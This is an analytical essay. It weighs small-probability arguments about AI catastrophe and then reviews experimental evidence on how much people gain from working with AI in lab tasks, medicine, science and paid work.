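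Anyone who rejects the conclusion must either hold that, at some point in the chain, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in probability, or give up the assumption that "better than" carries over from one step to the next. Wilkinson finds both harder to accept than the conclusion. He also argues that if people reject it, their choices can depend on how well life went in some ancient civilisation, which they can't affect. But his argument is about which option is better, and leaves open whether anyone is obliged to take it. Many readers will find the conclusion strange enough to doubt one of the steps, even if they can't say which.

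Most of the argument over AI doesn't depend on settling this dispute because, as Price pointed out, the probabilities that researchers quote are not tiny. Even the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration estimated 0.12 percent, which is twelve times Buffon's line. The public's estimate of 1 in 15 million suggests that nearly all the forecasters could be wrong by a wide margin, but anyone who thinks so has to argue about AI rather than about the mathematics of small numbers.

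The objection is stronger against a different probability, the chance that one person's work prevents the catastrophe. People often confuse the two and say that a 10 percent risk of extinction makes AI safety the obvious career. Suppose 10,000 people spend their whole careers on the problem, together remove a tenth of that risk, and contribute equally. Each person then has a one in a million chance of preventing the catastrophe.

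| Probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths among 8 billion people | Chance that one person's career prevents it | Expected lives saved by that career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| 1% | 80 million | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.00008 |

Even if the risk is 10 percent, the person will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. Under Buffon's rule, each of the 10,000 should do something else. If they all followed it, the risk would stay at 10 percent instead of falling to 9, and the expected death toll would be 80 million higher. So any threshold should apply to what a group can do together. The same reasoning explains why people vote, and why a town builds a flood wall although no single brick is likely to save anybody.

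If the probability is one in a billion, the case fails, at least for people alive today. It would take 12,500 such careers to save one expected life, and almost any nurse saves more. The case could succeed only if we also count future generations. If a billion people lived at any one time for the next billion years, each for a century, ten million billion lives would be at stake, and the expected loss from a one-in-a-billion risk would be ten million lives. At that probability, the dispute between Monton and Wilkinson matters, and so does whether people who will never exist lose anything, but we can take a 1 percent risk seriously without settling either question.

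The weakest number in the example is the assumption that 10,000 people would remove a tenth of the risk. No survey supports it, and the number of expected lives saved changes in proportion to it. If they removed only a thousandth of the risk, a career would save 80 expected lives at a 10 percent risk and less than one at 0.1 percent. If they removed none, because nobody knows how to make such systems safe, the last column would be zero in every row. It could even be negative, since some safety research makes AI more useful and may speed up its development. The economist Charles Jones has calculated how much spending the expected losses would justify, and that amount also depends on how much of the risk the work would remove. Someone choosing between safety work and training nurses will probably learn more by asking what a particular project could change than by trying to determine whether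 the probability of catastrophe is 3 percent or 6 percent.

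## Measuring in experiments what people and AI gain by working together

It is easier to test whether people gain much from working with AI than to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Researchers can give the same task to people alone, to an AI alone and to people using the AI, and compare the scores. They have run hundreds of such experiments, although most don't test the AI alone. The measured gain depends heavily on which scores they compare.

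### Choosing the comparison

For *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 people online, who each labelled 30 items with or without an AI's suggestions. Some looked for fake hotel reviews, and others identified birds in photographs. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives the accuracy on each task of people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI.

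| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Pair compared with the person | Pair compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI augmented people in both tasks, and by more on the hotel reviews, but the pair achieved synergy only on the birds. Anyone who accepted every suggestion about the reviews would have scored 73 percent, so people lost 4 points by wrongly overruling the AI. A company selling the review checker could truthfully advertise a gain of 14 points, even though its customers would get better results by using the software alone.

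A rough calculation shows how the same arrangement can help in one task and hurt in the other. Suppose the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. On the hotel reviews, both would be right 40 percent of the time and both wrong 12 percent, so the person would have to choose between two different answers in the other 48 percent. Always siding with the AI would be correct in about seven in ten of those disagreements. People's overall score of 69 percent implies that they chose correctly in only about six in ten. On the birds, people would have been correct in about six in ten disagreements if they had always trusted themselves, but they chose correctly in nearly nine in ten. If they had chosen correctly every time, they would have scored 88 percent on the reviews and 95 percent on the birds.

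Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Cabrera and colleagues' experiment made that judgement needlessly hard by telling participants that the AI was 90 percent accurate, when ten of the 30 items came from groups on which it did much worse. But participants in both tasks heard the same figure, so the figure alone can't explain why people and AI together did well on one task and badly on the other.

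Augmentation is the right measure when a person has to stay involved. If the law requires a doctor to sign every diagnosis, a hospital needs to know whether doctors do better with the AI than without it, and how well the AI does alone matters less. Synergy is the right measure when an organisation is free to use either the person or the AI alone. Even then, average accuracy can mislead, because a person who slightly lowers it may be worth keeping if they catch the rare mistake that would kill someone.

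### The two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. One experiment may measure accuracy and another the quality of an essay, so researchers first put the results on a common scale. The usual choice here is an effect size called Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary around the average. J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. If people alone average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, and people with AI average 66.4, then g is about 0.64. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than 74 percent of people without it. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

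The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI that classify or predict. In October 2026 the same researchers released a successor limited to generative AI, which produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). It draws on almost entirely different studies and reaches much the same result.

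| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence on augmentation | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| Augmentation, g (95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Evidence on synergy | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments |
| Synergy, g (95% confidence interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

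AI usually helps people, but a person and AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone called this loss, found in 2024, "our most surprising finding". He also said companies should not give up on collaboration because of it, since they could learn which kinds work.

The finding on augmentation has far more evidence behind it than the finding on synergy. The 2024 meta-analysis included only experiments that tested the AI alone, but the 2026 one dropped that requirement, and only 9 percent of its effect sizes can be used to measure synergy. Leaving out eight unusual experiments moves the synergy figure from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still clearly negative. Another reason the augmentation figure may be somewhat too high is that smaller experiments in both meta-analyses reported larger gains over people alone, a pattern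 that can arise when journals are more willing to publish favorable results. Neither meta-analysis found a significant pattern of that kind for synergy.

The synergy test is also a little harsh, because researchers pick out the better partner after seeing the scores. Chance will sometimes make one partner look better than it is, which raises the score the pair has to beat. A manager who has never run the test wouldn't know which partner to pick.

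The results behind both averages vary widely, and more than 90 percent of that variation comes from differences between the studies rather than chance, so neither average is a forecast for any particular job. An effect size also puts gains in speed and accuracy on the same scale, though an employer may care about only one of them.

AI agents did almost all the work of the 2026 meta-analysis. OpenAI models screened 15,495 records, selected the 420 papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from Anthropic rechecked another 30. It agreed with 90 percent of the decisions made from abstracts and 83 percent of those made from whole papers, and it found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose data it checked. That is encouraging, but with a sample of only 30, as many as one paper in ten could still contain errors. The agents also considered only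 peer-reviewed work in English, so the meta-analysis leaves out recent experiments still awaiting review.

### When the pair does better

In the 2024 data, the best predictor of synergy was which partner was stronger alone. Pairs did better than either partner alone when the person was stronger (g = 0.46), but fell well short of the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). The bird and hotel review results fit this pattern.

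Augmentation is also greatest when the AI is strong, because a person has more to gain from a more capable partner. The 2026 meta-analysis again found larger gains over people alone when the AI was the stronger partner, mainly in decision tasks. A very large improvement in people's performance can therefore be a sign that the AI would be at least as accurate without them.

The type of task mattered too. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues separated decisions, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, from creation, in which they produce something open-ended such as a text or an image. A person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone on decisions (g = −0.27) and apparently better on creation (g = 0.19). The creation estimate comes from only 34 effect sizes, and the true effect could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically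 significant. One explanation is that creative work mixes parts that need insight with routine parts, so each partner can do what it does best. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between them.

This suggests giving the person and the AI different parts of the work. Few experiments had tested this by 2023. Only three in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain (g = 0.22) was too uncertain to rely on. By 2026 there was more evidence, and experiments with some division of labour showed more augmentation and better results on synergy.

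These patterns are useful leads, but they don't establish causes. Researchers who divide the work may also choose tasks that are easy to divide, or recruit more skilled people. The 2026 analysis tested many such features one at a time without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of the patterns may be due to chance. The two meta-analyses got different results on whether it matters if the AI explains its answers. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but were associated with larger gains for people in the 2026 one.

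### A study that reports synergy

Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. Their main data come from the *ChatBench* experiment, for which Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) turned 396 multiple-choice questions from a standard AI test into conversations. The questions covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. They earned ten cents for each correct answer and could not paste the question into the chat.

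Riedl and Weidmann analyse data on 667 people and 11,008 answers. People alone got 55.5 percent right. After allowing for the difficulty of the questions, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that Llama raised people's performance by 16 percentage points and GPT-4o by 24. They report that GPT-4o alone scored 71 percent and that people using it did better. Llama also helped people, even though it scored only 39 percent alone, which was worse than they did without it.

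The paper defines synergy as improvement from the joint process that neither the person's nor the AI's own contribution can explain. Knowing when to accept the AI's answer counts towards it. This differs from testing whether the pair beats the better partner. The headline gains of 16 and 24 points compare the pair with the person alone, so in the terms used here they measure augmentation.

To check that people were doing more than copying the AI, Riedl and Weidmann looked at questions that the AI alone usually got wrong. Working with the AI still helped people on these questions, raising a 50 percent chance of a correct answer to about 69 percent. On questions that the AI could usually solve, a 50 percent chance would have risen to about 80 percent.

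The study's most original contribution is a separate measure of how well each person works with AI. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a person's ability and the question's difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly, and a person whose ability is one unit higher has a 73 percent chance. Riedl and Weidmann estimate two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. The correlation between them was 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered more questions alone. People who did best alone therefore tended to stay near the top when they used AI, but the rankings changed considerably. Weaker performers gained most, and the variance in ability fell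 by 59 percent, partly because the strongest people had little room to improve.

People who were good at working with AI seemed to think more about what the chatbot knew. Riedl and Weidmann had a language model rate the participants' messages for signs of this, such as supplying missing background or questioning a doubtful answer. Participants with higher ratings performed better with AI, but not credibly better alone. The explanation could be simpler, since a clear message will get a better reply whatever its writer was thinking. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that their data can't establish a cause.

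They also applied their method to an older experiment, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which the AI displayed an answer, its confidence and sometimes an explanation, and people could not reply. The 1,621 participants judged whether reviews of books or beer were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 81.5 percent, the AI alone 84 percent and people using the AI 88.9 percent. When the AI was right, people using it did 11.3 points better than people alone, and when it was wrong they did 13.2 points worse. The AI got 23 questions wrong across the three tasks, and people using it did worse than people alone on every one.

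Riedl and Weidmann contrast this with real collaboration, because the gains came from deferring to an AI that happened to be right most of the time. But the pair did better than either partner alone on all three tasks, so it meets the stricter test of synergy that Vaccaro and colleagues use. The advantage appears solid on the reviews, but on the logic questions it might not hold with a different set, since there were only 20.

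### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the researchers tested the AI alone. The scores of 71 and 39 percent come from a test in which the model had to reply with a single letter. Chang and colleagues also let each model answer freely, as it would in a chat, so it could work through the problem. The averages below combine their results for each subject, weighted by number of questions.

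| Model | AI alone, single letter | AI alone, free answer | Person with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 87% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 64% | 69% to 73% |

When GPT-4o can answer freely instead of with a single letter, it scores about 9 points higher alone than the pair does, so the synergy becomes a loss. Free answers are the fairer comparison, because participants were chatting with a model that could write as much as it needed. The free-answer scores also weaken the evidence from questions that the AI supposedly couldn't solve. On high school mathematics, GPT-4o scored 49 percent with single letters and 85 percent with free answers. Many participants may therefore have simply adopted a correct answer that the model gave in chat but not in the single-letter test.

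People working with Llama still come out ahead, but only if all the questions are treated as one task. People were better than Llama at the moral questions, and Llama was at least as good as people at the rest. Giving each subject to whichever was better at it would have scored about 70 percent, roughly what people and Llama achieved by conversing.

This objection does not apply to all of Riedl and Weidmann's evidence. One of their analyses does use the free answers. In it, on questions that both partners would probably get wrong alone, pairs did 4.6 points better than they would have by always following the more accurate partner. Conversation had a real but modest benefit on this limited set of questions.

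The conversations also show a cause of failure that the bird and hotel experiments could not. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 cases in which people gave a wrong answer with GPT-4o's help, although the model alone had answered correctly in all 50 attempts. The model had given the person the right answer in only 36 percent of these cases. More often, people had asked a different or incomplete question, for instance by leaving out a number, and the reply was wrong or unclear. The ban on pasting probably made this worse, but people often describe problems badly outside the laboratory too.

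The two bodies of evidence therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. Both show that AI helps people a good deal. Adding a person tends to lower accuracy when the AI is clearly stronger and researchers test it fairly, but when the two are more evenly matched, the pair can equal or beat the better one. The remaining disagreement is mostly over what to call synergy. When reading these studies side by side, it helps to check what the pair was compared with before looking at the size of the gain.

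### What happens as AI improves

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024 and are much weaker than the models people use in late 2026. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis may not describe current systems either. Much of the evidence in the 2026 meta-analysis presumably comes from earlier models too, because peer review takes time.

The 2024 results suggest that if the AI became the stronger partner in every task and nothing else changed, average synergy would fall from −0.23 to −0.54. The 2026 figure of −0.35 is lower than the 2024 figure, but the confidence intervals overlap and the studies differ in many ways, so it is not good evidence of a decline.

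Chess has already been through this change. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion, Garry Kasparov, began to promote matches in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the machines. Riedl and Weidmann similarly found that working well with AI is partly a separate ability. But the programs kept improving, and by the late 2010s a player who overruled the best of them was far more likely to add a mistake than to correct one.

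Most work differs from chess in ways that could keep people useful for longer. A chess program does the whole task, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. An architect has to find out what the client wants, and a teacher has to notice that a pupil is upset. If AI remains weak at some part of a job, a person who does that part can still improve the result, even if the AI is better at everything else. The results from hospitals, laboratories and firms are a better guide to whether people can still contribute in this way than results from multiple-choice tests.

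Skill at working with AI could also become more valuable. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, using AI roughly halved the advantage of being good at answering the questions without it, while skill at collaborating helped slightly more on questions where the AI was strong. Even skilled users could still do worse than a strong AI alone. The study also didn't test whether training improves the skill, which a school or foundation would want to know before paying for courses.

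The experiments only partly support the distraction argument's premise that the gains are large and need deliberate effort. Participants in Chang and colleagues' study improved by 16 to 24 points when given a chatbot, with no training in how to use it. Gains of that kind will probably spread without much public attention. Synergy is rarer and seems to need more deliberate work, such as deciding who does which part of a job and testing the result against the AI alone.

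Research into how people can catch an AI's mistakes would help people work with AI, and would also interest those who worry about catastrophe. Many plans for keeping AI safe rely on a person to notice its mistakes, but in the one-way advice experiment, when the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have without its help.

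## Measuring the gain in medicine, science and paid work

A higher test score helps people only if it changes something outside the test. A patient benefits if a better diagnosis leads to better treatment, and an employer benefits if faster work raises revenue or lowers costs. Researchers rarely measure whether gains from AI lead to benefits like these. When they have, the final benefit has usually been smaller or less certain than the initial improvement.

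### Medicine

On 22 October 2026, the journal *Science* published a Microsoft study in which an AI system called MAI-DxO far outscored physicians at diagnosing simulated patients. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) had described how the evaluation works. Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The physician or the AI asks questions and orders tests, and a language model with access to the full case file reveals only the findings they request. Another model grades the final diagnosis, accepting it if the treatment would be largely the same as for the correct one. MAI-DxO has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One argues against the leading diagnosis, and another vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little.

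The 2026 study took its 304 hardest cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and added a second group of ordinary emergencies, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). It compared the AI with individual physicians who worked without it. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues tested physicians working with AI. They randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose up to six written cases, either with OpenAI's GPT-4 and their usual references or with the references alone. The two studies used different cases and scoring, so only comparisons within a row are valid.

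| Study | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, complex cases | 36% | Not tested | 83% |
| Microsoft, emergency cases | 47% | Not tested | 80% |
| Goh and colleagues, written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |

Results like Microsoft's measure what the AI can do alone, so they are better evidence for automation. They are often mistakenly cited as gains from collaboration. In Goh's trial, GPT-4 alone scored far higher than the physicians, but giving it to them raised their score by only 2 points, which could easily be chance.

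The Microsoft result is also weaker evidence for automation than it looks. The physicians scored 22 percent on the complex cases without textbooks or online references and 36 percent with them, so the AI's lead depends partly on what help physicians are allowed. Physicians in a real hospital could also consult specialists, but the study did not test teams. The journal chooses its cases because they are puzzling, so they are a poor guide to how often the AI would order needless tests for someone with a cold. The emergency cases reduce this problem, but they were also simulated.

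Other recent tests gave mixed results. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, gave 29 standard cases to 21 general-purpose language models and found that they often made mistakes during the diagnostic process, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. They graded each stage of the reasoning, whereas Microsoft's accuracy score depends on the final diagnosis, which a model can get right even after handling earlier steps badly. In another *Science* study, with real patients, an AI did better than doctors from written information alone. David Reich, the chief clinical officer of Mount Sinai Health System in New York, thought the technology might be ready for use, but told Michigan Public (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026) that the open question was "how the heck do you introduce it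 into clinical workflows" so that care improves.

Microsoft's next study may not answer that question. The company plans to have patients at a Boston hospital interact with MAI-DxO, then compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. The patients would be real instead of simulated, but the study would still compare the AI with physicians rather than test them together.

Randomised trials have begun to measure how much AI helps doctors. In a 2025 trial, Goh and colleagues tested 92 physicians on treatment decisions, such as whether to start a drug, rather than on diagnoses. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case, but they did no better than GPT-4 alone. This pattern, augmentation without synergy, was usual in the pooled experiments when the AI was the stronger partner.

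The best evidence from real patients comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where the MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal. In the other, an AI scored each mammogram for risk, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores. The radiologists in that group could also see which areas the AI had marked as suspicious.

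This arrangement found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, and reduced the number of readings by 44 percent. Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and include tumours that the earlier screening missed. The results, published in January 2026, were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This is good evidence that the AI method is not meaningfully worse, but the apparent improvement could be chance, and nobody yet knows whether the method saves lives.

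MASAI is a success for collaboration, though a good part of the gain came from replacing people. The AI assisted one radiologist and took over the second radiologist's reading of most scans. Because a radiologist still read every scan, the trial can't show what would have happened if the AI had cleared the lowest-risk scans by itself. Testing that would be useful for a country short of radiologists.

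A 2025 study by OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health followed nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Kenya. An AI checked clinicians' notes in the background and warned them when it detected a likely mistake. Reviewers found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Their patients were slightly more likely to report feeling better, but this difference could be due to chance. At first, clinicians left many of the most serious warnings unresolved. They began to act on more of the warnings after Penda had colleagues coach them and gave them feedback on their use of the tool, so the software alone would probably have achieved less.

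Keeping a doctor involved only helps if the doctor remains good at the job. Researchers in Poland compared colonoscopies that experienced specialists performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it for other patients. The share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The patients or the workload may also have changed, so this is weak evidence that AI caused the decline. If it did, a hospital that relies on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes may gradually lose that protection, and would need to have its doctors practise without AI.

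### Science

Scientists have adopted AI quickly. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, drew on an inventory of specialised scientific models, 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half the scientists used AI every day. They said it saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research.

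The same scientists spend some of those seven hours checking what the AI produced. Mihai Codreanu, a Google economist who co-led the study, calls this a verification tax in an interview in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). Nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on checking. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking has about five and a quarter left.

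Those remaining hours may not produce discoveries at the same rate as before, because AI helps the scientists think of experiments faster than they can carry them out. About 41 percent of them had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years.

A formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows why this limits the gain. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

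1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose that reading, coding and writing take up 40 percent of the time in a chemist's project and laboratory work takes the rest. If AI doubles the speed of the reading, coding and writing, the project goes 1.25 times as fast. If AI did them instantly, the project would go only about 1.67 times as fast, because the laboratory work would take just as long as before. At that point, another robot or technician would help more than better AI.

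The formula leaves out the gain that could come from using AI to choose better experiments. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a year gains nothing from a thousand candidates unless it can tell which ones are promising. Codreanu thinks AI could help rank them, but the study did not measure the quality of the hypotheses. About half the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, even though most thought it had broadened research agendas. If many of the extra ideas are safe ones, the backlog is less valuable than its size suggests.

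It is not clear how long people will be needed for the slow stages. In fields where researchers can test an idea by computer, AI may soon handle most of the process. Codreanu expects people to remain necessary for clinical testing, replication and expert judgement in the short and medium term. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Ross King describes laboratories where robots carry out experiments and an AI uses the results to choose the next ones. He built two of the first such systems, Adam and Eve, which worked on yeast genetics and early drug discovery. He calls the abilities of people and AI complementary, since people still have better practical knowledge of laboratory work and are better at recognising which questions matter. But he also supports the goal of automating Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050 and thinks progress is ahead of schedule, so he does not seem to expect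 people to keep these advantages.

For now, scientists remain closely involved. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. When developing a specific research question, scientists usually supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. When using it to carry out research, they followed up on about a third of its output, and more often when the task required greater expertise. These findings describe a working partnership, but they can't show whether the follow-up improved the science. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, employs or pays all three researchers.

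One result should no longer be cited in this debate. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, reported that in a field experiment at a large company, an AI tool had helped scientists discover 44 percent more new materials. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

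Mathematics and theoretical computer science avoid the laboratory bottleneck, because a computer can check a proof. They also show well what people can add after an AI has made a discovery. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted two assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. One of these problems, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and many researchers assumed nobody could lower the exponent. The new algorithm lowers it to 1.9992.

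Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then worked to understand it, simplified it, strengthened the result and derived further consequences. For instance, they removed the original algorithm's need for randomness. Claude also verified the main results in the proof-checking language Lean.

The AI made the breakthrough, but earlier human work mattered. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. Vassilevska Williams later gave two publicly available Claude models the relevant papers and unpublished notes on one of those attempts, and each model found the central step in under half an hour. Without the notes, neither model found it in three tries. The experiment was small and informal, but it suggests that specialists can get much more from the same AI by knowing which approach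 to suggest.

Whether the final paper is an example of synergy is harder to judge. It is better than the proof that Alman and Vassilevska Williams received, and they had not found the algorithm without AI. But nobody reported asking the AI to simplify and strengthen its own proof, so the comparison with AI alone is missing here too. The direct practical value is tiny. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1 percent of the steps, and the new method's overheads would more than cancel that. The main benefit is better understanding, which the two researchers worked to improve.

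### Paid work

The best-known study of AI in a firm is by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They followed 5,172 customer support agents at a software company as it introduced an AI tool that suggested replies during live chats. The company introduced the tool in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting. Agents with the tool resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Novices and weaker agents improved by about 30 percent, while the best agents became slightly faster and their quality fell a little. The tool was trained on past conversations, and newcomers seem to have learned from it what the best agents already did.

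The tool augmented the agents, but augmentation can still lead to fewer jobs. If each agent resolves 15 percent more problems per hour and customers have no more problems than before, the company needs about 13 percent fewer agent hours. If better support attracts more customers, the company may need just as many hours as before. An experiment that measures only output per hour doesn't show which will happen.

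In 2025, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues ran an experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. During a one-day workshop, participants developed ideas for new products, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Pairs without AI produced solutions 0.24 standard deviations better than those of individuals without AI. The improvement over the same baseline was 0.37 for individuals with AI and 0.39 for pairs with AI, and both groups also finished sooner. On average, giving a person AI helped at least as much as giving them a colleague. Pairs with AI were more likely to produce the very best ideas, which may matter more than average quality to a company that will launch only one product.

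The experiment supports Mollick's claim that AI augments people, but it relied on judges' ratings of the ideas and did not measure sales. It also did not test the AI working alone. With a strong enough model, the company might get equally good ideas by having the AI produce a hundred and one person choose among them.

Harang Ju and Sinan Aral randomly assigned 2,310 people to make advertisements for a think tank, either with another person or with an AI agent that could write and edit alongside them. In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, they reported 60 percent more output per worker in the teams with AI. Those teams wrote better text, while the all-human teams chose better images. To measure the value of the work, Ju and Aral ran the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them about five million times. Overall, the two kinds of team did about equally well.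 The gain was therefore in quantity, which is worth much more to a client who needs many advertisements than to one who needs a single good one.

The strongest warning against relying on people's own estimates comes from programming. In early 2025, METR, which later reviewed Anthropic's risk report, recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

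METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. Developers from the original study now seemed to be about 18 percent faster with AI and new recruits about 4 percent faster, although both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers had stopped submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which excluded some of the work where AI helped most. Models have improved a lot since the original study, so the slowdown it found can't be used to judge current tools. But it is still good evidence that people can be wrong even about whether AI saves them time.

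This affects how much weight to give surveys. The scientists' seven hours are their own estimates, and the figures in *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) are also self-reported. In its survey of 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026, a third of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9 percent who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

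Even an accurate estimate of time saved doesn't measure its value, because that depends on what the worker does with the time. They might do extra research, take a longer break or correct the AI's mistakes elsewhere. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that AI users reported saving about 3 percent of their time, but that their pay and recorded hours had barely changed by 2024. Firms may have kept the benefit, or workers may have had easier days. Some forecasts multiply hours saved by an hourly wage, which assumes that every hour saved became equally productive work.

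### Whether the gains need a push

The argument for shifting attention from catastrophe to collaboration depends on the assumption that these gains won't arrive by themselves. Brynjolfsson made a version of that case in a 2022 essay, *The Turing Trap*. Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine can imitate a person, and Brynjolfsson thinks too many engineers have made imitation their goal. A machine that does what a person does can replace that person, which weakens the person's bargaining power and moves income towards the machine's owners. People remain necessary when machines do things that people can't, and such machines may also create new kinds of work. Brynjolfsson accepts some automation, but he argues that engineers, executives and governments each have reasons to pursue more of it than would be best for everyone.

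Tax is the most concrete of these reasons. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at over 25 percent and software and equipment at about 5 percent. Suppose a company pays $50,000 a year to have a person do a job, of which $13,000 goes in tax. Software would do it for $45,000, of which $2,000 is tax. The company saves $5,000 by switching, but the government loses $11,000, so together they are $6,000 worse off. This assumes that the worker finds something equally worthwhile to do, and the loss is larger if they don't.

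Acemoglu and Restrepo call such cases "so-so" automation, technology that is just good enough to replace workers but adds little to productivity. The argument is weaker against excellent automation. If the software cost $10,000 instead of $45,000, replacing the person would produce a real saving, which would be lost by keeping them on the task. A government that wanted to protect the worker could then tax part of the saving and spend it on retraining or income support. As AI improves, more cases are likely to be of this kind, and steering towards augmentation will become more expensive.

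Firms and workers have adopted AI without any public campaign. The software company in Brynjolfsson's study bought its tool to improve support, and the developers in METR's study grew reluctant to work without AI. Lazer and colleagues report that some 45 percent of American workers use AI for their jobs at least monthly. A firm that can get 15 percent more work from its staff by using AI has a strong reason to do so. Competition should then push its rivals to do the same, and lead firms to pass some of the benefit to customers.

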